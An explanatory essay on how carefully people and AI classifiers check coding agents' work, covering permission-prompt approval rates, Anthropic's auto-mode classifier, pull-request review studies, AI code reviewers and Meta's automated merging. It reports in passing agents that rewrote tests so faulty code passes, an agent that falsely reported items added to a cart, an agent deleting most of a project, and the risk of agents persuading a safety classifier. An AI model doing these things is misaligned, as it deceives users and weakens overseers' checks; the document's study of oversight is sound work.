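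The reply is still invented, which limits what the agent can do with it. An agent can thoroughly test the code for a payment page against a simulation, but it can't use one to book a hotel room, because the simulated reply doesn't show whether the real hotel is full. A simulation can also become outdated. If the payment company starts to require an extra field and nobody updates the simulation, the agent's code will pass every test and then fail with the first real customer. It is worth running the code once against the real service before the merge, with a small payment and a key that can't authorize a larger one.

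## How carefully people check agents' work before accepting it

Working on a copy prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects what is wrong with the result. Researchers have measured people's attention best for single actions, where a user sees one command and allows or refuses it. There is more evidence about reviews of finished work, but it is harder to interpret because most of it comes from public records of pull requests, which show whether someone accepted a change but not whether the change was good.

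### Approving one action at a time

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of prompts, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Measuring how carefully people check requires showing them a command they ought to refuse.

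Many users also turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

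Zhong and colleagues identified problems with user review as a cause in 105 of their 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of the 105, actions went ahead without a prompt, for example because the user had switched to a mode that allows every action. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide. Some reports had both problems. One uninformative prompt showed `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

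Prompts can also annoy people into removing a useful protection. A user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its protection against deleting files so the agent could clear up some duplicates. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

### A test with dangerous commands

Anthropic tested people's attention directly with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research company for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if a tester approved it.

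Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

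If both had checked every command, the testers would have added only six catches to the classifier's 937.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop could be because people who click through prompts quickly are more likely to reach 50.

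Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little to lose, and might have refused the same command on their own computers. On the other hand, they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the danger was visible in the command itself, as it would not be with a command such as `cargo build`. The rate in everyday work could be quite different from 13.6%, but it would have to be several times higher for these approvals to be a dependable safeguard.

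The classifier's 89% also depends on the commands in the test. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted inside the company, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In those cases, it usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic says auto mode can't replace careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

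In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests, more than three times the share in Anthropic's test, even though many of these requests were harder to judge. For example, the agent might ask to send an approved recipient a file that it had built from forbidden data several steps earlier.

The likely reason is that half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and each volunteer made only 12 decisions. A typical decision took about 16 seconds. In an ordinary session, a dangerous command is rare and appears among dozens of harmless ones, as it did in Anthropic's test. Experiments that present many faults in a short time therefore probably overstate how many people would catch at work. The same caution applies to experiments on code review.

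### Why users reject more plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts a task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. People seem to pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, which is encouraging for methods that collect a whole session's changes into one review.

A plan is much easier to read than a diff. It describes the work in ordinary language, so the user can compare it with what they had in mind. A diff may contain hundreds of lines of code, and the user has to work out what the code does.

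Users may also reject a plan without having found an error, because they prefer a different approach or because the plan reminds them of something they forgot to mention. The figure doesn't measure how many accepted plans were bad. It is evidence that users engage with plans, but not that they detect mistakes in them.

### How many agents' pull requests people review

Pull request review is closer to what disposable copies need, because a person judges finished changes. Many studies use AIDev, a collection of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub.

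*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests from this collection, in projects that at least 500 GitHub users had bookmarked. Maintainers, the people who run a project, merged 6,774 (61%) of the pull requests.

It is much harder to establish how many of these changes a person reviewed, and three studies report results that look contradictory. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted written review comments. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared review records for different agents. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected the full history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026.

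| Source | Agents' pull requests included | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 33,596 in projects with at least 100 bookmarks | 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only by AI, and 16% had some human participation |
| *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* | 11,048 closed ones in projects with at least 500 bookmarks | 11% had no human comment |
| *Not All Agents Are Equal* | Those of several agents, compared with each other | Review records covered from 5.4% (Codex) to 51.2% (Copilot) |
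| Agarwal and colleagues | Merged ones only | The share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026 |

Differences in what counts as a review probably explain much of this. Duma and colleagues treat a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read it carefully and approved it without comment. A comment doesn't prove care either, since "thanks" counts as human participation. The projects and dates also differ, and habits changed quickly during this period.

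Comparing agents' work with people's work in the same projects avoids some of these problems. Duma and colleagues did this and found human participation in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones. By this measure, people gave agents' work about as much attention as they gave each other's.

The content of the comments differed, however. About 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with less than 2% of those on people's pull requests. Someone may give such an instruction after reading the code closely, or after seeing only that the check failed.

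Agarwal and colleagues also found that by February 2026, the share of merged pull requests without human review was close to the same for agents as for people, whose share stayed at about 14%. But maintainers merged agents' work faster than people's in every month of the study. The developer who had started the agent was the only person who examined the work in 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the author was the only person who examined it in 21.5% of human ones. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise.

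When an agent works on a disposable copy, the person who requested the work is normally also the one who reviews and merges it. Knowing what they asked for helps them judge the result, but they may also want the task finished, and no colleague checks the change independently.

In projects that sometimes merged without review, 69% of the agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of their reorganisations of code and 25% of their bug fixes. Agarwal and colleagues think teams save their attention for changes that seem risky.

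Reviewers who don't read the tests may be making a mistake, because they use passing tests as evidence that the rest of the code works. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that changed what a test checked for instead of fixing the program. The test then passes even though the fault remains, which may falsely reassure a reviewer who reads only the program.

### Whether reviewers become less careful with experience

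The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test happened within a single session. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar decline over months. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents, and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the share that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments reviewers left on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. But a typical review arrived 13.5 hours after the pull request opened, up from 3.9 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that pull requests waited longer in a queue and got less attention once a reviewer looked at them.

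Yu and colleagues found some evidence that the rise in approvals wasn't due to the agents getting better. Approvals depended more on how many agents' pull requests a person had already reviewed than on the date. If the agents had improved, new and experienced reviewers alike should have approved more of their work. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either.

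Still, Yu and colleagues didn't measure the code's quality, and acknowledge that more approvals would be reasonable if the code had improved. Experienced reviewers may also have learned which mistakes an agent tends to make, and need fewer comments to deal with them. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved only 42% of the time. That doesn't look like automatic approval, though it isn't directly comparable to the 97% for permission prompts, because a reviewer can comment first and approve later.

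A follow-up analysis, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found that approvals rose with experience. The data did not support two of its predictions: that reviewers' comments would show less effort, and that this change would come before the rise in approvals.

Other evidence points towards more review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more demanding or that the first version was worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, more of the agents' work received some human review over time. This is compatible with the findings of Yu and colleagues, since projects may have started to require a review for every change while reviewers became quicker to approve.

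### Why merge rates don't measure error detection

The merge rate for agents' pull requests is a poor guide to how strict maintainers are, because they reject many for reasons other than faults in the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study in which people classified rejected pull requests by hand. Most had been abandoned by reviewers, were duplicates, or had failed builds or tests. In another study that it cites, most rejected pull requests were closed without any comment on a specific line.

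A project's history with a contributor also matters. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents, and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of a merge in both groups. Maintainers favoured people over programs before today's agents existed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites 2021 research in which maintainers merged 73% of people's pull requests but only 37% of those from bots, the simpler automatic programs of the time.

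The merge rate also varies with who reviewed the changes. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), maintainers merged 68% of the pull requests reviewed only by people and 45% of those reviewed only by AI. The paper suggests that human involvement improves the outcome, but it is at least as likely that people review the changes they already want and leave the rest to AI reviewers.

*Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes which found that a merge is weak evidence of the quality of the code afterwards. It also cites a study in which maintainers merged most pull requests from Claude Code, but nearly half of them only after a person had revised the work, so in at least those cases someone had found something to change.

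### How many known faults reviewers find

To measure detection, researchers have to plant faults and count how many the reviewers report. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) did this with ordinary code review and reported that reviewers working without AI found a median of 50% of the planted issues.

This is a useful baseline for human review. These people were assigned to review code and still missed about half of what the researchers had planted. A user who merges an agent's work at the end of the day is unlikely to do better.

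Experiments on AI-written code have mostly measured attention or preference instead of error detection. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated, although people had written all the code. Participants looked at a passage for up to 60% longer when it had the label, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly.

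The files contained planted faults to make the task realistic, but Khojah and colleagues didn't count how many the participants found. The extra time may have helped participants find more faults, or they may have looked longer at the same lines without noticing anything new.

In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 111 students and 14 professionals to choose from pairs of fixes that language models had written for real security flaws. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participants that a person had written one of the fixes, and let them choose again. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the claim.

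The participants favoured fixes that seemed correct, came with a clear explanation of how they removed the flaw, kept the program's other functions and looked easy to install. It is reasonable to value clarity, but language models are very good at writing clear explanations, even for code that is wrong.

Surveys suggest that developers know their checks are incomplete. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners surveyed reported less initial trust in AI-written pull requests than in human ones. But they described largely the same range of checks for both, so their lower trust doesn't seem to change how they review very much.

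*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people about how they read AI-generated code before running it. A quarter said they read every line thoroughly. Another 45% read the code but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it immediately. All but one had accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug.

Respondents who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53), which is some evidence that careful reading helps. But they may also be better programmers or give the AI easier tasks, and a careless reader might not notice a bug for months. The most common check was running the code and looking at the output, which 73% of respondents did. Only 27% used unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately.

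### Checking an agent's finished answers

The same difficulty appears outside programming. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people using Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In the first of three small studies, 12 employees of a technology company gave the agent several tasks at once. They could watch it work, step in at any time and read a summary at the end.

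| Task | Attempts completed | Ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a particular pizza in an online shopping cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In 16 of the 31 attempts, the agent made a mistake that the user didn't correct. In the failed pizza order, the user had also asked for side dishes. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items, and the user believed it, but the cart contained only two. The user would have seen the error by checking the cart.

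In the second study, 12 people had to decide whether an agent's finished answer was correct. When they accepted a wrong one, they often said the agent's approach was reasonable. The study compared three displays, and people found the fewest errors with a flowchart that emphasised the agent's steps. A third study tested a display based on the most successful of the three. Its 12 participants found errors faster than with the old display but weren't noticeably more accurate, and they were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

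These studies are too small to give reliable percentages, but they show that people can read a sensible list of steps and not check the result, even when it is in front of them.

### Automation bias and work left undone

Psychologists call this kind of misplaced trust automation bias. People rely too much on an automatic system and check less themselves. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis applies a distinction from automation research to code review. In an error of commission, the reviewer accepts something wrong that the system produced, such as a duplicate of an existing routine. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to notice something the system left out, such as a test or code to handle a failure.

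The 2024 code review experiment found a similar effect with AI reviewers. One group of participants started from an automatic review that had found an average of 42% of the planted issues. They barely looked beyond that list, and their final reviews also contained a median of 50% of the issues. Adding everything that people find on their own should have brought them well above 50%.

A diff makes reviewers more likely to miss what an agent left undone, because it shows only what the agent changed. Suppose a shop asks an agent to let customers delete their accounts. The agent writes code that removes a customer's details from the tables for names, addresses and orders. Each line is correct, and a test confirms that the customer can no longer log in. But the customer's support messages, which are stored in a fourth table, remain. That table doesn't appear in the diff, so a reviewer can notice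 the problem only if they already know about the table or search for it.

In the recipe task in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, the user asked for *all* the tuna appetisers. In most of the wrong attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the section with the appetiser recipes. Even if every recipe on its list was genuine, the user would have had to visit the site to learn that others were missing.

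Unchanged code can also make a correct-looking change dangerous. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) describes a flaw that depends on code outside the diff, so a reviewer who reads only the changed lines can't fully explain it, however careful they are. The earlier merge example, in which a shop refunded less than a cent for shipping, had the same problem.

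People may also look for the wrong kind of evidence. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites a study of 22 professional analysts who checked AI-generated data analyses. They first looked at what the AI had done, and only asked whether the result made sense once something looked wrong. This works if the mistake is visible in the procedure, but a missing table or an unread part of a web page often isn't.

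### More code for the same reviewers

Agents also give people more work to check. According to Anthropic, its business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Suppose a developer spends two hours a day reviewing eight pull requests, at 15 minutes each. With 25% more pull requests, they need another half hour or have to cut each review to 12 minutes. If the number doubles, they need four hours in total or have to cut each review to seven and a half minutes.

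*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites evidence that people rely on AI more when its output takes more work to check. A long diff has more places for a fault and also gives the reviewer more reason to skim. Maintainers do seem wary of large changes. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* reports that for every agent in one analysis, larger changes were less likely to be merged.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) says that thorough human review of all AI-generated code is unlikely because there is so much of it. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports studies in which developers using AI released more software, but also worked longer hours and fixed more problems after release. A problem fixed after release has got past every earlier check, including any review before the merge.

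### Are outcomes easier to check than actions?

The GoEX paper argued that people can judge an agent's results more easily than its proposed actions. The detection rates seem to support this, but they were measured under very different conditions. Code reviewers who were looking for faults found about half of the planted issues, while Anthropic's testers, who were trying to get on with a coding task, refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who also knew that their job was to judge requests, refused 45% of the unsafe ones with only an ordinary prompt, which is close to the code reviewers' rate.

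So the gap may depend less on whether people review actions or outcomes than on how often they must decide and whether they expect to find something wrong. Reviewing outcomes still has an advantage, because it can replace a hundred interruptions with one decision. The rejection rate for plans suggests that people take such decisions more seriously. The advantage disappears if that one decision covers so many changes that nobody reads them.

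Outcomes also contain information that commands lack, as in the `cargo build` example. A person can run a finished program to see whether it works, which is impossible with a proposal. These are good reasons to prefer reviewing outcomes when the harm is a visible change outside the task. They are much weaker when the harm is a subtle fault in code the user asked for, or something the agent forgot to do, because the reviewer then has to understand the work, much as they would a complicated command.

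The claim is therefore plausible for out-of-place changes but unproven for the rest. A fairer test would use the same hidden damage in both conditions. Half the participants would see each command before it ran, and the other half would see a diff at the end. Both groups would work on a real task for several hours, with only one or two harmful changes among hundreds of harmless ones. The researchers would measure how many harmful changes each group stopped, how much good work it rejected, and how long it took.

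## What helps reviewers catch more

The amount a reviewer has to read at once is the easiest part of a review to change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises research in which people found fewer defects in large diffs and wrote less useful comments on them. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files and found that each additional file lowered by about 8.7% the odds that a given file received a comment. If that rate held throughout, going from 5 files to 15 would cut the odds by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

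Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed faults, so Rahman and colleagues also checked which files developers later changed in a bug fix. These made up over 60% of files in pull requests with two or three files, 35% in those with ten, and over 59% in those with more than 20. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. But these results don't justify aiming for ten files, because the overall link with pull request size was weak and the measure is crude. A file that developers change often will be part of many bug fixes however well someone reviewed it.

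A sensible rule is to limit each merge to one purpose. If an agent fixes a bug and also renames 40 files, the user can ask for two merges. Splitting makes review harder if it separates a changed function from the code that calls it, because neither half makes sense alone.

The order of the files matters too. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers planted two defects in a change and varied which one came first. It reports that participants were 64% more likely to find a defect in the first file than in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically by default. A tool for reviewing agents' work could instead list deletions and changes outside the project first.

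### Three kinds of summary

A session summary can take several forms. In the `cargo build` example, where a tampered library reads an SSH key and edits the shell configuration, a reviewer would see the following.

| Summary | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Line diff | The line added to the shell configuration | Which command added it, and that the script read the key |
| Effects by command | `cargo build` changed the shell configuration | That the script read the key |
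| Record of accesses | The script tried to read the key, and whether the system allowed it | What the script did with the key |

Reviewers usually see changes as a line diff, which gives them the exact text they need to judge code. A line diff works badly for a deleted folder with thousands of files, where one line naming the folder and the command would be clearer. YoloFS can list changes by command because its journal marks where each command ends.

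The evidence for showing effects is promising but indirect. Wu and colleagues, using a judging model, and Hossain and colleagues, using volunteers, both got results that favoured showing effects, but neither group compared summaries of finished work for human reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* lists test logs and records of a change's origin among the aids that researchers still need to evaluate.

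Only the record of accesses can reveal a theft that changed no files. YoloFS's permission prompts name the program, so a user can tell whether Git or an unfamiliar build script is trying to read the key. But a build can open thousands of files, and a complete record would be unreadable. A list of only blocked accesses and permitted accesses to sensitive files is more useful. If a script has already read a key, the user can at least see this in the record and revoke the key.

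These summaries should come from the system's records, not the agent's account of its work. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its action classifier reads, so the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. When the company included those messages and the tools' output, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

### Automated review before the human one

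An AI reviewer comments on possible faults in a pull request, usually before a person looks at it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) describes 2024 research in which models trained for this caught more bugs than people working without help, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the model did alone.

Current models still miss a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude models 90 agent-written changes for Django, a toolkit for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and the researchers' own checks. The models could run code, and each worked at several effort settings, which control how much a model does before it answers.

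| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort | Cost per review, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% | $0.12 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% | $0.05 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

Haiku at medium effort had the highest rate of false alarms, at 20%. If one in six incoming changes is wrong, 83% are correct before review, and 91% of the changes that Opus accepts at high effort would be correct.

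These cases were hard because the ordinary tests had missed every fault. For 32 of the 55 changes labeled wrong, the task description may also not have required what the stricter test checked, so the reviewer may have been right to accept some of them.

In real projects nobody knows how many faults a change contains, so field studies mostly count how often developers act on review comments. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies replies to CodeRabbit, a popular AI reviewer. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studies comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's own reviewer. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examines the code that AI reviewers propose.

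| Source | What counted as acting on a comment | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marked it as resolved or reported a fix | 71% |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted it | 36.4% |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | The project adopted the proposed code | 16.6% |

Much of the spread probably comes from how the results were measured. A developer can mark a comment as resolved just to close it. Lin and colleagues had to leave out the roughly 90% of comments that got no reply, and people may reply mainly when they disagree. The tools also differ. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 of them in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Short comments that included code led to more changes.

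Estimates of false alarms vary just as much. Developers rejected 35.8% of CodeRabbit's comments about functional faults as invalid. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect, though an engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it. The reviewer uses several agents that look for bugs and verify each other's findings. It raised the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments from 16% to 54%, but a review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25.

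False alarms matter because someone has to check them. Trębacz and colleagues estimate the value of a comment as:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct saves the team 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes on average. With a 10% chance, the team loses 8 minutes on average. OpenAI therefore tuned its reviewer to make fewer, more reliable comments and accepted that it would miss more faults.

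Reviewers may barely look beyond the AI's list, as in the 2024 experiment with planted issues. Reading the diff before opening the AI's comments might help, but that experiment didn't test it.

### Anthropic's classifier for single actions

Someone who reviews only finished work sees an upload or a remote deletion too late to prevent it. Claude Code's auto mode has a classifier check such actions before they run. The classifier skips edits inside the project, which the user can review later through version control.

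The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything suspicious, and a slower check then reconsiders whatever the filter blocked. Besides the overall rates mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave separate figures in March 2026 for the fast filter and for data leaks:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
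| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

When dangerous actions are rare, even a 0.4% false alarm rate can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about 8 of them and block about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

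In August Anthropic reported that the classifier's miss rate on attacks designed by outside testers had since fallen from 12% to 7%. OpenAI has a similar system. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it denied 90.3% of invented overeager actions and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. The companies used different test cases, so these rates don't show which system is better.

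### When two checks miss the same defects

A second check adds most when it fails on different cases from the first. Suppose a change contains 100 defects, and checks A and B each miss 30% of them. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

| How the checks fail | B's misses among the 30 that A missed | B's misses among the 70 that A found | Share that both miss |
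|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 9 | 21 | 9% |
| Often on the same defects | 21 | 9 | 21% |
| Always on the same defects | 30 | 0 | 30% |

These rates are invented, but they illustrate how much the overlap matters. B is equally accurate in every row but adds nothing in the last one.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writing model and a reviewing model from the same family come close to the last row, because they share training data and blind spots. Measured results are less extreme. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents written by Claude. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, so the second review added something. One review by Claude and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

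But the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Models from different developers also share errors. Song cites a comparison in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

A different reviewer can even do harm. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write programs for 116 problems and review each other's work. The table shows the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

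| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

As a reviewer, GPT-5.5 improved its own programs but made Opus's worse. The reviewers couldn't run the code, and they submitted a corrected program instead of comments, so a bad correction replaced good code. If the reviewer only comments, a person can still reject a bad suggestion.

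OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and review it. When Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer on known faults, it caught a larger share of the faults in human-written code than of those in the model's own code. This could be because the model overlooks the same kinds of faults when reviewing as when writing, although its faults may also be harder to find.

### Tests that the agent may have changed

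Tests give evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, and a disposable copy is a good place to run them. But a change can pass the tests and still be wrong in ways they don't check. Shen and colleagues cite a project that wrote stricter tests for a popular benchmark. The stricter tests rejected about a fifth of the leading agents' changes that had passed the original ones.

The agent can also change a test to make it pass, as in some of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, but this doesn't seem to be typical. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests in Java projects. Those involving an agent were more likely than the others to add tests, and less likely to modify or delete them. New tests can still be weak, especially if they rely on mocks, simulated components that may behave differently from the real ones. *Are Coding Agents Generating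 Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of agents' Git commits to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits to tests.

It is safer to test the agent's code with both the original tests and the agent's version of them. If an original test fails, a person has to decide whether the code is wrong or the task was meant to change that behaviour. YoloFS users could also set the test folder to "write-ask", so that the agent needs permission to edit it.

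Reviewers can read the tests first. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who did so found more defects in the tests and just as many in the rest of the code.

### A second person for risky files

Some teams require a second approval for changes to sensitive files, such as those that control logins, payments or the structure of a database. It helps if the second reviewer knows the code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites research in which parts of a program had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked experience with that code. The research covered only human-written code.

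A list of sensitive files is easy to enforce, but dangerous changes can occur elsewhere. Anthropic's AI reviewer flagged a one-line change to a live service. The change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in.

Meta instead uses a model to estimate each change's risk. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that later cause an incident. A second reviewer would then have to read only a tenth of the changes, but would not see 40% of the harmful ones. Two people can also miss the same defects, particularly if both read only the diff.

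### Merging low-risk changes without a person

Reviewers have limited time to divide among these aids. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose 51% in a year, the average change doubled in size, and the share reviewed within a day fell. AI reviewers save some time, but they save the least on large changes, where people need the most help. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports that an AI reviewer cut average review time by up to 29% in a company trial, with the greatest effect on small changes. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that pull requests reviewed by Copilot merged faster, but that the advantage shrank as changes grew.

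Teams could instead stop asking people to review changes that are unlikely to cause harm. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a day and spends 15 minutes reviewing each, or 25 hours in total. If 50 of them don't need human review, the team can spend 30 minutes on each of the other 50 in the same 25 hours. Since tired reviewers miss much of what they read, the team could catch more faults overall.

Meta's system, RADAR, does this for some changes. An AI-written change normally has to pass three checks:

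1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code and sources of changes without a good record.
2. The risk model must rank the change among the safest, with a stricter limit for less proven sources.
3. A language model reads the change and must be confident that it is safe.

RADAR waits for a fixed time before merging an approved change, and a person can still reject the change during the wait. Meta's coding agent works from standard instructions for each kind of task, and a set of instructions qualifies only after 60 days without an incident. Meta excludes any set with "test" in its name so that a person reviews changes to the tests.

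RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. Developers later reversed its changes a third as often as others, and its changes caused incidents a fiftieth as often. The typical review time, including the wait, was 35% shorter than with human review. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so its reversal and incident rates would be lower even if its review added nothing. These rates also include only harm that someone noticed.

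Adams and colleagues' results make a reasonable case for automating routine work, such as removing unused code, in a company that releases changes gradually and monitors the results. The case is weaker for someone who merges an agent's work on a laptop, without a risk model or a record of past incidents. Some engineers already check more closely where mistakes would matter more. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes Claude Code users who rely on the classifier for ordinary coding but check each action themselves when the agent works on live systems or writes to other people.
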